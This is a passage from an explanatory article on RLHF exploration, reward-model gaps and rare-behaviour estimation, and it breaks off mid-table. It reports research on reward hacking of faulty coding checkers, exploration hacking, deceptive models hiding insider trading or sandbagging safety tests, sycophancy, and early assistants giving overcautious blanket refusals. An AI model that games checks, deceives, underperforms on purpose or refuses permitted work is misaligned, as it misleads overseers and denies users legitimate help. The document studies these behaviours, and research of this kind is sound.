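1. Draw a prompt. The current policy writes one answer and the starting policy writes another.
2. A judge picks the better answer.
3. Add the comparison to all the earlier ones.
4. Choose the next policy by minimising

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^{+})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{+})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^{-})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{-})}\right)$$

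Here *ỹ* is the starting policy's answer, *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The sum after the minus sign is ordinary DPO. The sum multiplied by α is the bonus, which shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to give the starting policy's answers, so minimising it moves probability towards other answers.

Suppose a prompt has one common answer and one rare one, and both models have written the common answer in every comparison so far. Because the two answers in each pair are identical, the DPO part is the same for every policy and does not change the policy during training. The bonus makes the next policy write the rare answer more often. If judges reject that answer, the DPO part makes it less likely again. If they prefer it, the bonus has led to a better answer that ordinary sampling might have missed for a long time.

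Xie and colleagues prove that, in a case they constructed with two answers, DPO without a bonus, sampling from its own latest policy, has a constant chance of staying clearly below the best policy for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that the best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. The formula gives about 260 rounds for 0.02 and 134,000 for 0.01. These numbers are only illustrative, since the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

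The number of comparisons XPO needs does not depend on β in this way. It grows in proportion to coverability, which measures how well one fixed mixture of answers could cover everything that the available policies might write. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that training finds the true minimum in step 4, which is hard because the objective isn't convex.

With only two possible answers, probability taken from one must go to the other. A language model has many possible answers, and the bonus doesn't determine which of them replace the ordinary one. Some of that probability could go to gibberish, which judges would then have to read and reject.

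### Bonuses that fail to explore

In a preliminary experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. Li and Yan later showed that the choice of which answers to compare can undo the benefit of a bonus. For example, VPO, a 2024 method similar to XPO, takes both answers from the current policy. If the quality of two answers is uncertain, the bonus makes the policy write both, so the judge keeps comparing them with each other rather than with a better third answer.

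XPO avoids this by always comparing against the starting policy, but those comparisons can be uninformative too. Suppose the starting policy nearly always writes an answer worth 0, and the policy being trained must choose between answers worth 8 and 6. These two answers would beat the usual one 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that this kind of delay can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. XPO's guarantee allows for this delay because it contains a factor that also grows exponentially with the range.

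Their solution is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the answer used for comparison improves over time. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses the same pairing and adds a bonus for uncertainty to each reward score.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a different fault in the theory behind several bonuses. In that theory, the bonus favors reward models under which the best achievable reward, after the KL penalty, is higher. But adding 10 to every score raises that reward without changing what the policy writes, so the bonus produces no exploration. The versions people ran, including XPO, contain adjustments that avoid this problem.

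Li and colleagues then tested their own family of bonuses against the earlier ones. Each method ran for three rounds with a reward model as the judge. The table shows how often the trained policy beat its starting model.

| Bonus | Mistral model | Llama 3 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| SELM, another method from 2024 | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
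| New bonus, best of three versions | 81.0% | 75.0% |

The earlier bonuses sometimes did worse than no bonus. The new one gained about two points, though part of that may come from reporting the best of three versions. It also hardly changed the variety of the answers. The share of four-word sequences that were distinct was 84.2% without a bonus and between 84.2% and 84.5% with one.

The gains were larger when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues removed the mathematics problems that the starting model could solve within two attempts and trained policies on the remaining 12,000 or so. They then gave each policy 16 attempts at every problem in three standard tests. The average share of problems solved at least once was 56.9% without a bonus and about 62% with one. This is the best evidence here that exploration can recover an excellent answer that the policy seldom writes, like answer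 D in the earlier example. But a program checked the answers, so a rare correct solution got full credit as soon as it appeared, whereas a human judge might not recognise an unusual answer as good.

### Choosing which answers to judge

A developer can also keep the policy's training objective unchanged and choose more carefully which of its answers people compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind attached several small networks to one reward model, each of which scores an answer separately. Where the scores differ, the reward model is uncertain, and the algorithm uses that uncertainty to choose which two answers to show the judge.

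Asghari and colleagues tested a new method with a 9-billion-parameter policy and a simulated judge. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the performance of RLHF with a fixed set of 200,000 judgements. By extrapolation, they project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction, because the new method also updated both models after every 64 comparisons and made a small change to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing.

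Selecting which of the policy's answers to judge can bring only small gains. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used about 1,700 judgements from a GPT model to train a cheaper evaluator. Selecting a varied set of answers for judgement, rather than a random one, raised scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

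In the same study, the roughly 3,000 human-written examples mostly got high scores because contributors had been trying to write well. Balancing the scores would have meant discarding more than 80% of the examples. Such answers include too few bad ones for training an evaluator. Answers from other language models are cheaper and can include more bad ones, but those models may fail to produce the same kinds of answers that the policy does not produce.

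Adversarial search looks for the reward model's mistakes. For example, a developer could train a separate policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly and a second one scores poorly, then have people judge them and add the results to the training data. This can find overrated answers like C, the bad answer with a high score. Finding underrated answers like D would require searching for low-scoring answers that another evaluator rates highly, which is harder because nearly all low-scoring text is bad. Either search will miss mistakes that both evaluators make, and they are likely to make the same mistakes if they learned from the same comparisons.

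### Judgements that the policy cannot use

Improving the reward model does not always improve the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a square and reach a goal, using a judge's comparisons of short stretches of movement. In one common method, the judge compares the stretches on which several reward models disagree most. Most of these came from places the agent no longer visited. Having the judge compare only the agent's recent movements worked much better, even though the resulting reward model could differ from the true reward.

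A policy learns from the scores of what it currently does, so correcting the reward model's scores for other behaviour doesn't affect the policy's next update unless the reward model generalises from the correction. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. It would explain why earlier studies often found that elaborate ways of choosing questions did hardly better than random choice. In further tests on simulated walking robots, Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history, hoping to find rewarding behaviour. The agent performed worse than when they asked only about its recent behaviour.

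In the four-answer example, suppose judges establish that D deserves a score of 5 instead of −2. With β = 0.5, the trained policy writes D about five times in a million. The next 10,000 training samples would contain D only 0.05 times on average, so the policy would almost certainly learn nothing from the correction. The judges could have rejected C instead of examining D, and C made up 88% of the policy's answers. If the only aim is to improve the current policy with a fixed number of judgements, most of those judgements should go to answers it currently writes.

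Some of this waste is avoidable. A developer who restarts the policy from its original state, where D has a probability of 1%, would get about 100 examples of D in 10,000 samples and could then use the corrected score. The developer could also train the policy to imitate D directly. The extra questions in the robot experiments were a weak kind of exploration, because they covered only behaviour the agent had already tried.

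But a developer may also want to know whether the policy is avoiding anything valuable. Hu and colleagues measured how well their agents performed, which doesn't answer that question. A judgement can show that people prefer frank medical answers to the evasive ones the policy now gives, even if that judgement doesn't change the policy.

The two aims also call for different samples. Answers chosen because reward models disagree about them may be useful for training, but their average quality is weak evidence about the quality of avoided answers in general. To estimate that quality, the developer needs a random sample of avoided answers, or at least known selection probabilities so that importance weighting can correct the result.

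### What a small random share could detect

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 comparisons at $10 each, for a total of $500,000, which is about Lambert's figure for a smaller contract. It sets aside 2% of them, or 1,000 comparisons costing $10,000, to compare the policy's usual answer with one it now rarely writes. The developer draws the rare answers at random from a pool written by the starting policy, older policies, other models and people. Training loses only 2% of its judgements, a tenth of the smallest share that Hu and colleagues tested.

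What the sample can find depends on how common a kind of answer is in the pool.

| Share of the pool | Expected number in 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

It takes several comparisons to show that the reward model underrates a style. Suppose the reward model predicts that a style will beat the usual answer 30% of the time, but people would prefer it 80% of the time. If the developer compares ten examples of the style with the usual answer and flags the style when it wins six or more, they will catch the mistake about 97% of the time. If the 30% prediction is right, they will still flag the style about 5% of the time. That is about five false alarms for every 100 styles predicted correctly, so the developer should collect more comparisons for any style they flag.

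The sample can also estimate how many avoided answers are better than the usual ones, but judges' mistakes can greatly distort that estimate when the true share is low. If 2% are better and judges pick the wrong answer 5% of the time, about 68 of the 1,000 avoided answers will win, but only 19 of those will actually be better. Sending the 68 winners to a second judge costs another $680. If the judges' mistakes are independent, about 20 answers will win again, and 18 of those will actually be better. A second judge won't correct mistakes caused by faults or merits that most people miss.

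These judgements cost $10 each, much less than random loans, but their results apply only to outputs in the pool. If the pool contains no frank medical answers, no number of comparisons would show whether people want them.

### Who writes the unusual answers

Most of these methods explore using answers sampled from the policy itself. XPO samples from the current policy and the one that training started from. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the judge chooses between answers the policy has just generated, with each token sampled from the five most likely. An answer that begins with the sixth most likely token can't appear until training changes that ranking. A bonus can make rare answers more common, but it can't reward an answer that the policy never samples.

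When a reward model is trained only on a policy's outputs, its training data depends on what the policy writes. A lender has less control over its data, because applicants fill in the forms and the lender only decides whom to approve. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that language models trained to explore too little could resist further reinforcement learning. Adding answers from people and other models makes the data less dependent on the policy, but someone still has to think to ask for the kind of answer that is missing.

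## Tests of evaluators on behaviour missing from the samples

Before releasing a model, a developer usually has people or another model check a sample of its outputs for faults. If the checkers find none, the developer still needs to know how common faults could be.

### What a clean sample can establish

If a fault occurs in a share *p* of outputs, the chance that 1,000 independent outputs contain none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

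$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

At 95% confidence, finding no faults in a sample of 1,000 outputs rules out only fault rates above about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 faults in ten million uses. The upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to one fault in ten million uses would take 30 million outputs with no faults found. If the checkers miss half of all faults, these limits double.

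The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts people will use. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 1% of real use but is missing from the test, and a fault affects half the answers to it. The fault would occur about 50,000 times in ten million uses, and more tests on the same prompts would never reveal it. Similarly, a lender can't learn how refused applicants would have repaid by collecting more data on accepted ones. The bound also fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

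Even rewording a prompt can break the bound. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 14% with the worst rewording.

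Angell and colleagues also sampled more answers to each question without changing its wording. They put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models and counted the questions that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always using the likeliest next token | 10,000 random answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
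| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions. The judge, a fine-tuned language model, was probably more reliable than that. Even if every answer from Olmo that it flagged was harmless, it would have wrongly flagged only about one in 50,000 of that model's answers.

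### Behaviour that appears when someone asks

A behaviour can also be missing from a sample because nothing in the prompts calls for it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives an example. The non-profit research group wanted to study how models learn to cheat on coding tests, so it built about 750 problems with faulty checkers, covering 26 kinds of fault. One checker, for instance, accepted any program that contained a certain comment. A second, secure checker showed whether the program really worked.

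The team then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using the faulty checkers as the reward. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Someone who saw only the runs without that instruction could have concluded that these models couldn't find the faults.

EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two models had about the same ability, but samples from ordinary prompts would have made Qwen look far less capable. The fine-tuning doesn't explain much of that ability, because it mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

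The failure of the first runs was also specific to those models and problems. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that similar training on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b reliably produced cheating.

Asking the policy can also reveal good behaviour that it avoids, such as frank medical answers, but a refusal or a poor attempt doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

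### Estimating how often an unseen output occurs

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how likely a random input was to make a language model choose a particular next token. They used models small enough that they could check the estimates against the true probabilities, which they found by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. These probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which even the most common of these tokens would usually not appear.

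Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, samples them more often, and corrects for the oversampling with importance weights. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. The better of its two versions splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the token.

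That count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. Like Heckman's correction for loans, the method relies on an assumption about the distribution to estimate unseen cases. Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's tests, but they describe a case where it would fail. If a model applies a cryptographic hash function to its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

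Their error measure was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This weakened the comparison, because a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests with a measure that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

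Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the internal states closest to producing the token, generates variations on them, and repeats. If one state in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. This method was less biased than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better or about equally well when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and worse when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer worried about a catastrophic fault might therefore prefer activation extrapolation, which overestimates. Comparisons for the rarest tokens are imprecise because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs used to calculate the true values.

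### From single tokens to whole answers

Developers mostly worry about whole answers and actions, which can take many different forms. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, draw answers *x* from the copy, and calculate

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

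Here *k* is the number of answers, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to an answer, and *h* is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose ten of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each one. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, so the estimate is one in 100,000.

The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But Angell and colleagues left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, because there was nothing to compare the estimate with. The agreement was therefore not tested on the rarest harms, for which the method would be most useful. One of their estimates, for a question put to Phi-4, was five in a trillion, which is too small for ordinary sampling to check.

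An unsafe copy can also produce the wrong kind of example. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI gradually fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to exploit faulty checkers and tried to estimate how often it did so while exploits were still rare. The team fine-tuned a second copy on exploits, took the opening words of its reasoning, and had the first model continue from them. At the first checkpoint, the resulting estimate was three exploits in a billion attempts, but ordinary sampling gave about three in 10,000, a rate 100,000 times higher.

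The estimates were inaccurate because the copy's reasoning was about cheating, while most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned it. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had apparently found them by accident while trying to solve the problem. As with reweighted old answers, reasoning that the copy almost never produces will usually be missing from the sample. Later in training the estimates came closer to the true rate, though one was 140%.

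EleutherAI tried to predict, from estimates at the first few checkpoints, which kinds of exploit a model would eventually use in more than 10% of attempts. The rise in the estimates was more useful than their level, and it ranked all six that passed 10% above all ten that didn't. However, eight of those ten came from models with no training on exploits, so the test mostly measured how well the method could tell very different models apart.

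All these methods need someone to specify the behaviour and a judge that can recognise it. A developer could also look for good answers that the policy avoids by steering a copy of it towards, for example, frankness. The developer could then estimate how rarely the policy gives frank answers and have people judge the copy's outputs. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on harmful answers, flattery and invented facts.

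### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A deployed model will receive far more prompts than any test contains, and a few may be much riskier than the rest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the worst prompt will be. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The measured probability can be above zero even if no sampled answer has shown the behaviour, because the model's token probabilities give the chance of any particular text.

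They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Theory about extreme values suggests that, for large *n*,

$$-\log p_{\max}(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where *p*<sub>max</sub>(*n*) is the typical highest probability among *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest test prompts. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in 100,000 and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, the logarithm shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then about one in 1,600 for 10,000 prompts and one in 360 for 100,000.

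The main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

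Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways. A smaller test counted any answer that contained a key term. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their own estimates and reported accurate predictions for unseen prompts. However, they seem to have split their 7,725 reworded prompts at random, in which case nearly every original question would have had versions in both halves. The result would then apply only to new wordings of familiar questions. The forecast does not cover kinds of questions that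 are absent from the test.

### Judging a new policy from an old one's records

A developer may also have thousands of scored outputs from an old policy and want to estimate how well a new one would do without running it. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tries this on a word-guessing game, using a language model with half a billion parameters. After each guess at the secret word, players learn which letters are in the right place and which are in the word but in the wrong place. A flawed score gave too much credit for letters in the wrong place, so a policy could raise its score by delaying the solution.

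Seven attempts to produce such a policy by reinforcement learning failed. In the sixth, the policy began to drag out its games partway through training but stopped before the end, so checking only the final policy would have missed this. The researcher eventually produced cheating policies by training the model to imitate a scripted cheat. One of them solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the starting model, but did worse on a measure that also rewarded speed.

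The records came from 2,000 games played by a competent policy that chose a random word 15% of the time. The researcher used importance weighting to estimate each new policy's flawed score from these records, and could compare the estimate with the score from actual play.

| New policy | Score in play | Estimate from records | Effective share of the 2,000 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly different, still competent | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 64% |
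| Worse player | 0.355 | 0.365 | 12% |
| Much better player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% |
| Cheat, lightly trained | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0% |
| Cheat that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0% |
| Cheat that rarely solves | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0% |

The last column shows the effective sample size as a share of all the games. The researcher had decided in advance not to trust an estimate if this share was below 5%. Some estimates below that threshold were exactly right and one was far off, but the records alone weren't enough to tell reliably which were which. A low share didn't identify cheating either, because the much better player's share was also below 5%.

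The old policy's random guesses gave every word some chance of being played, but some games were still very unlikely. With 156 words to choose from, a word that the policy would play only as a random guess had about a 0.1% chance at each turn. A particular sequence of two such words had about a one-in-a-million chance, so 2,000 games would almost never include it. A lender that approves some loans at random doesn't have this problem because each loan depends on a single decision. A language model chooses hundreds of tokens per answer, so a little randomness at each token would cover even less of what a new policy might write.

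A better measure for separating these policies was the share of a new policy's guesses that the old policy would make almost only at random. This share was at most 5% for the competent policies, 12% for the worse player and 15–16% for the cheats. The experiment used one small model, one random seed and one flawed score, and this measure might also have missed a cheat that relied on ordinary words.

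### Detectors trained on borrowed examples

If a model's samples contain no examples of a behaviour, a developer can train a detector on examples from elsewhere. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports success with this approach using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. The researchers trained probes on answers that a model gave when told to be honest or deceptive, or on simple role-play. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUC, the ranking measure that the lending studies used, was between 0.96 and 0.999.

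When researchers set a probe to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. The probe would still be hard to use if deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, ten million answers contain 1,000 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch at least 950 of them. It would also flag about 100,000 honest answers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive.

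The source of the borrowed examples can matter a lot. EleutherAI compared three sources for the reasoning it used to draw out exploits. The middle column shows how often the model, early in training, produced an exploit after 100 words of that reasoning. The last column shows how well the resulting estimates predicted which exploits would become common, again as an AUC.

| Source of the reasoning | Led to an exploit | AUC of the prediction |
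| --- | --- | --- |
| A fine-tuned copy of the same model | 18.6% | 1.00 |
| A fine-tuned model from another family | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| Claude, asked to write plausible reasoning | 0.9% | 0.52 |

The exact AUCs are uncertain because there were only 16 cases to predict, but the model also assigned the highest probability to the copy's reasoning.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested one possible explanation for such results, that detectors fail mainly because their training examples come from the wrong model. To collect lies that the models themselves told, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted its earlier answer. The lies included false statements of fact, pretended inability, agreement with a user's mistake and invented explanations for a choice.

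One study fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies, training them on half the types of lie and holding out the other half for testing. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting a model without this fine-tuning. Adding more varied data didn't help. Training on one form of pretended inability improved detection of another, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost never detected deliberate underperformance.

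Examples from the right model were therefore not enough when they lacked the right type of behaviour. The probes may have done better because their training and test cases both involved deliberate deception, whereas some of the lies in the second study may not have been deliberate. For example, a model that picks an answer because of a hint may be unable to report the reason for its choice. The studies also used different models and kinds of detector, so comparing them can't establish why the probes did better.

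Hopkins and colleagues got their best results without any training on lies, by asking Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, whether an answer was a lie. It reached an AUC of 0.98–0.99. But when the researchers had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, it changed about a quarter of them. If GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B misjudged an answer in the same way, Qwen3-235B's judgement would have counted as correct.

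## What developers report from systems in use

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described how they trained a chatbot by RLHF. Contractors chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and, at every turn, chose between two answers that the model had written. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one.

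| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model, keeping the answer a reward model scored highest (usually out of 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| A series of policies trained by RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

About 19% of the helpfulness comparisons, and none of the harmfulness ones, came from policies that had already been through RLHF.

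### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

A reward model trained on the helpfulness data accurately predicted how often people would prefer one answer to another, at least for answers like those in its data. It was less reliable at higher scores, which Bai and colleagues attribute to a lack of data in that range.

In one test, developers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores at first, but the one used in training later gave it higher scores than the other. This test probably understates the problem, because the same models wrote the answers in both halves. If neither half contained a certain kind of answer, both reward models could overrate it.

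Anthropic addressed this with iterated RLHF, training on new comparisons from its best current policies together with all the old comparisons. It updated the policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, the team also had contractors talk to several versions at once. The final reward model agreed with contractors on 74% of test comparisons from the starting model but only 67% of those from RLHF policies. Some of that drop may just be because good answers are harder to tell apart.

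The new data helped. Bai and colleagues trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another using the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Contractors clearly preferred the second policy. But this was a single pair of runs, and only a third of the second policy's comparisons came from RLHF policies. The prompts used in policy training also differed, and Bai and colleagues think their contractors probably got better during the project. The result agrees with the simulations in which retraining reduced overoptimisation, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from fresh answers and how much from more varied ones.

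Bai and colleagues also found that the reward model made an error on human-written text. It scored two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other, written by Anthropic staff, was a confident explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270 (it is 538). The reward model scored the confident answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that it made this error because its training data contained only model-written answers.

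The reward model's preference for the false explanation of the election could equally be due to poor judgements by Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic did not expect them to check facts thoroughly, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If they would also have preferred the false explanation, the reward model would have learned the same mistake from their comparisons of such answers.

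### Good answers that the data left out

A gap in the harmfulness data affected what the policies avoided. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected comparisons. Contractors picked the more harmful answer, and the conversation continued from there, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what an excellent reply would look like. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their term for a policy that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it.

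The developers partly fixed the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This reduced the incentive for blanket refusals but added no judgements of better replies. To collect those, they planned to ask contractors to choose the best answer instead of the worst. This would work only if at least one of the two answers resembled what a hostage negotiator might write.

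According to Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023), Meta collected new comparisons on its latest chat models before each round of training to keep the reward model accurate on their answers. For the first few rounds, it fine-tuned each new policy only on the best answers sampled from the previous one. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming verse, so Meta began to include the best answers from all earlier versions in the fine-tuning data.

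Meta could notice this loss because an older version had written better rhymes. Comparing versions can't reveal a good answer that none of them wrote. Lost variety can also make errors hard to correct. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) reports that this happened once the model's outputs had become too similar.

### Data sources in OpenAI's recent system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety and testing, with each major model. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate among the model's training data, but this list covers training data in general, not just preference data. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention where preference judgements came from or which models wrote the judged answers,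 so an outsider can't use it to work out a figure like the 19% for Anthropic's chatbot.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, briefly describes how the company trains ChatGPT models. OpenAI first trains them on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. The policy writes the answers that are rewarded, but the rewards may be based on judgements of older answers.

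Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after releasing it to users and then withdrawing it. A company is much less likely to publish such an explanation when its policy stops giving a useful kind of answer without anyone noticing.

### Ratings from users

User feedback is plentiful and covers the answers a deployed model gives. But users can rate only the answers they see, and most ratings are voluntary.

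In an invented example, 1,000 users receive a flattering answer and another 1,000 receive a frank one, and 600 users in each group are satisfied. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 5% of the time for the flattering answer and 2% of the time for the frank one. In both groups, 3% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down.

| Answer | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share of ratings |
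| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | 60% | 30 | 12 | 71% |
| Frank | 60% | 12 | 12 | 50% |

A reward model trained on these ratings would score flattering answers higher than non-flattering ones, although users were equally satisfied with both. Whether users rate an answer depends partly on what they thought of it, so the labels are missing not at random.

Actions such as copying an answer or sharing it with a friend are even more common than ratings, but harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of bias. The data contain no definite dislikes, since someone who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it. Some answers also prompt more action than others. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy part of a friendly conversation, however much they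 enjoyed it.

Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. It trains one small network to estimate *p*, the chance that the user likes the answer, and another to estimate *t*, the chance that they are inclined to act. For an answer that nobody copied, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

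Suppose *p*, the chance that the user likes an answer, is 60% for both a factual answer and a conversational one, while *t*, the chance that the user copies an answer they like, is 80% for the factual answer and 10% for the conversational one. If the user copies neither, the chance that they liked the answer is 23% for the factual one and 57% for the conversational one. ImplicitRM uses these chances as partial labels, updates both networks, and repeats. The simplest alternative would count both as disliked.

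Wang and colleagues prove that this correction is unbiased if the estimated chances are right, but records of copying can't establish that they are. The records show only how often people copy an answer, which is *p* times *t*. If people copy conversational answers 6% of the time, that could mean 60% like them and 10% are inclined to act, or 10% like them and 60% are inclined to act. The training objective treats the two networks identically, so swapping their estimates would fit the data equally well. Choosing between these explanations requires information from outside the data, as in Hand and Henley's argument about refused loan applicants.

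The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known labels. They simulated users who reacted to only some of the answers they liked, then measured how well each reward model recovered the real labels. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the model did no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | No reaction counts as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
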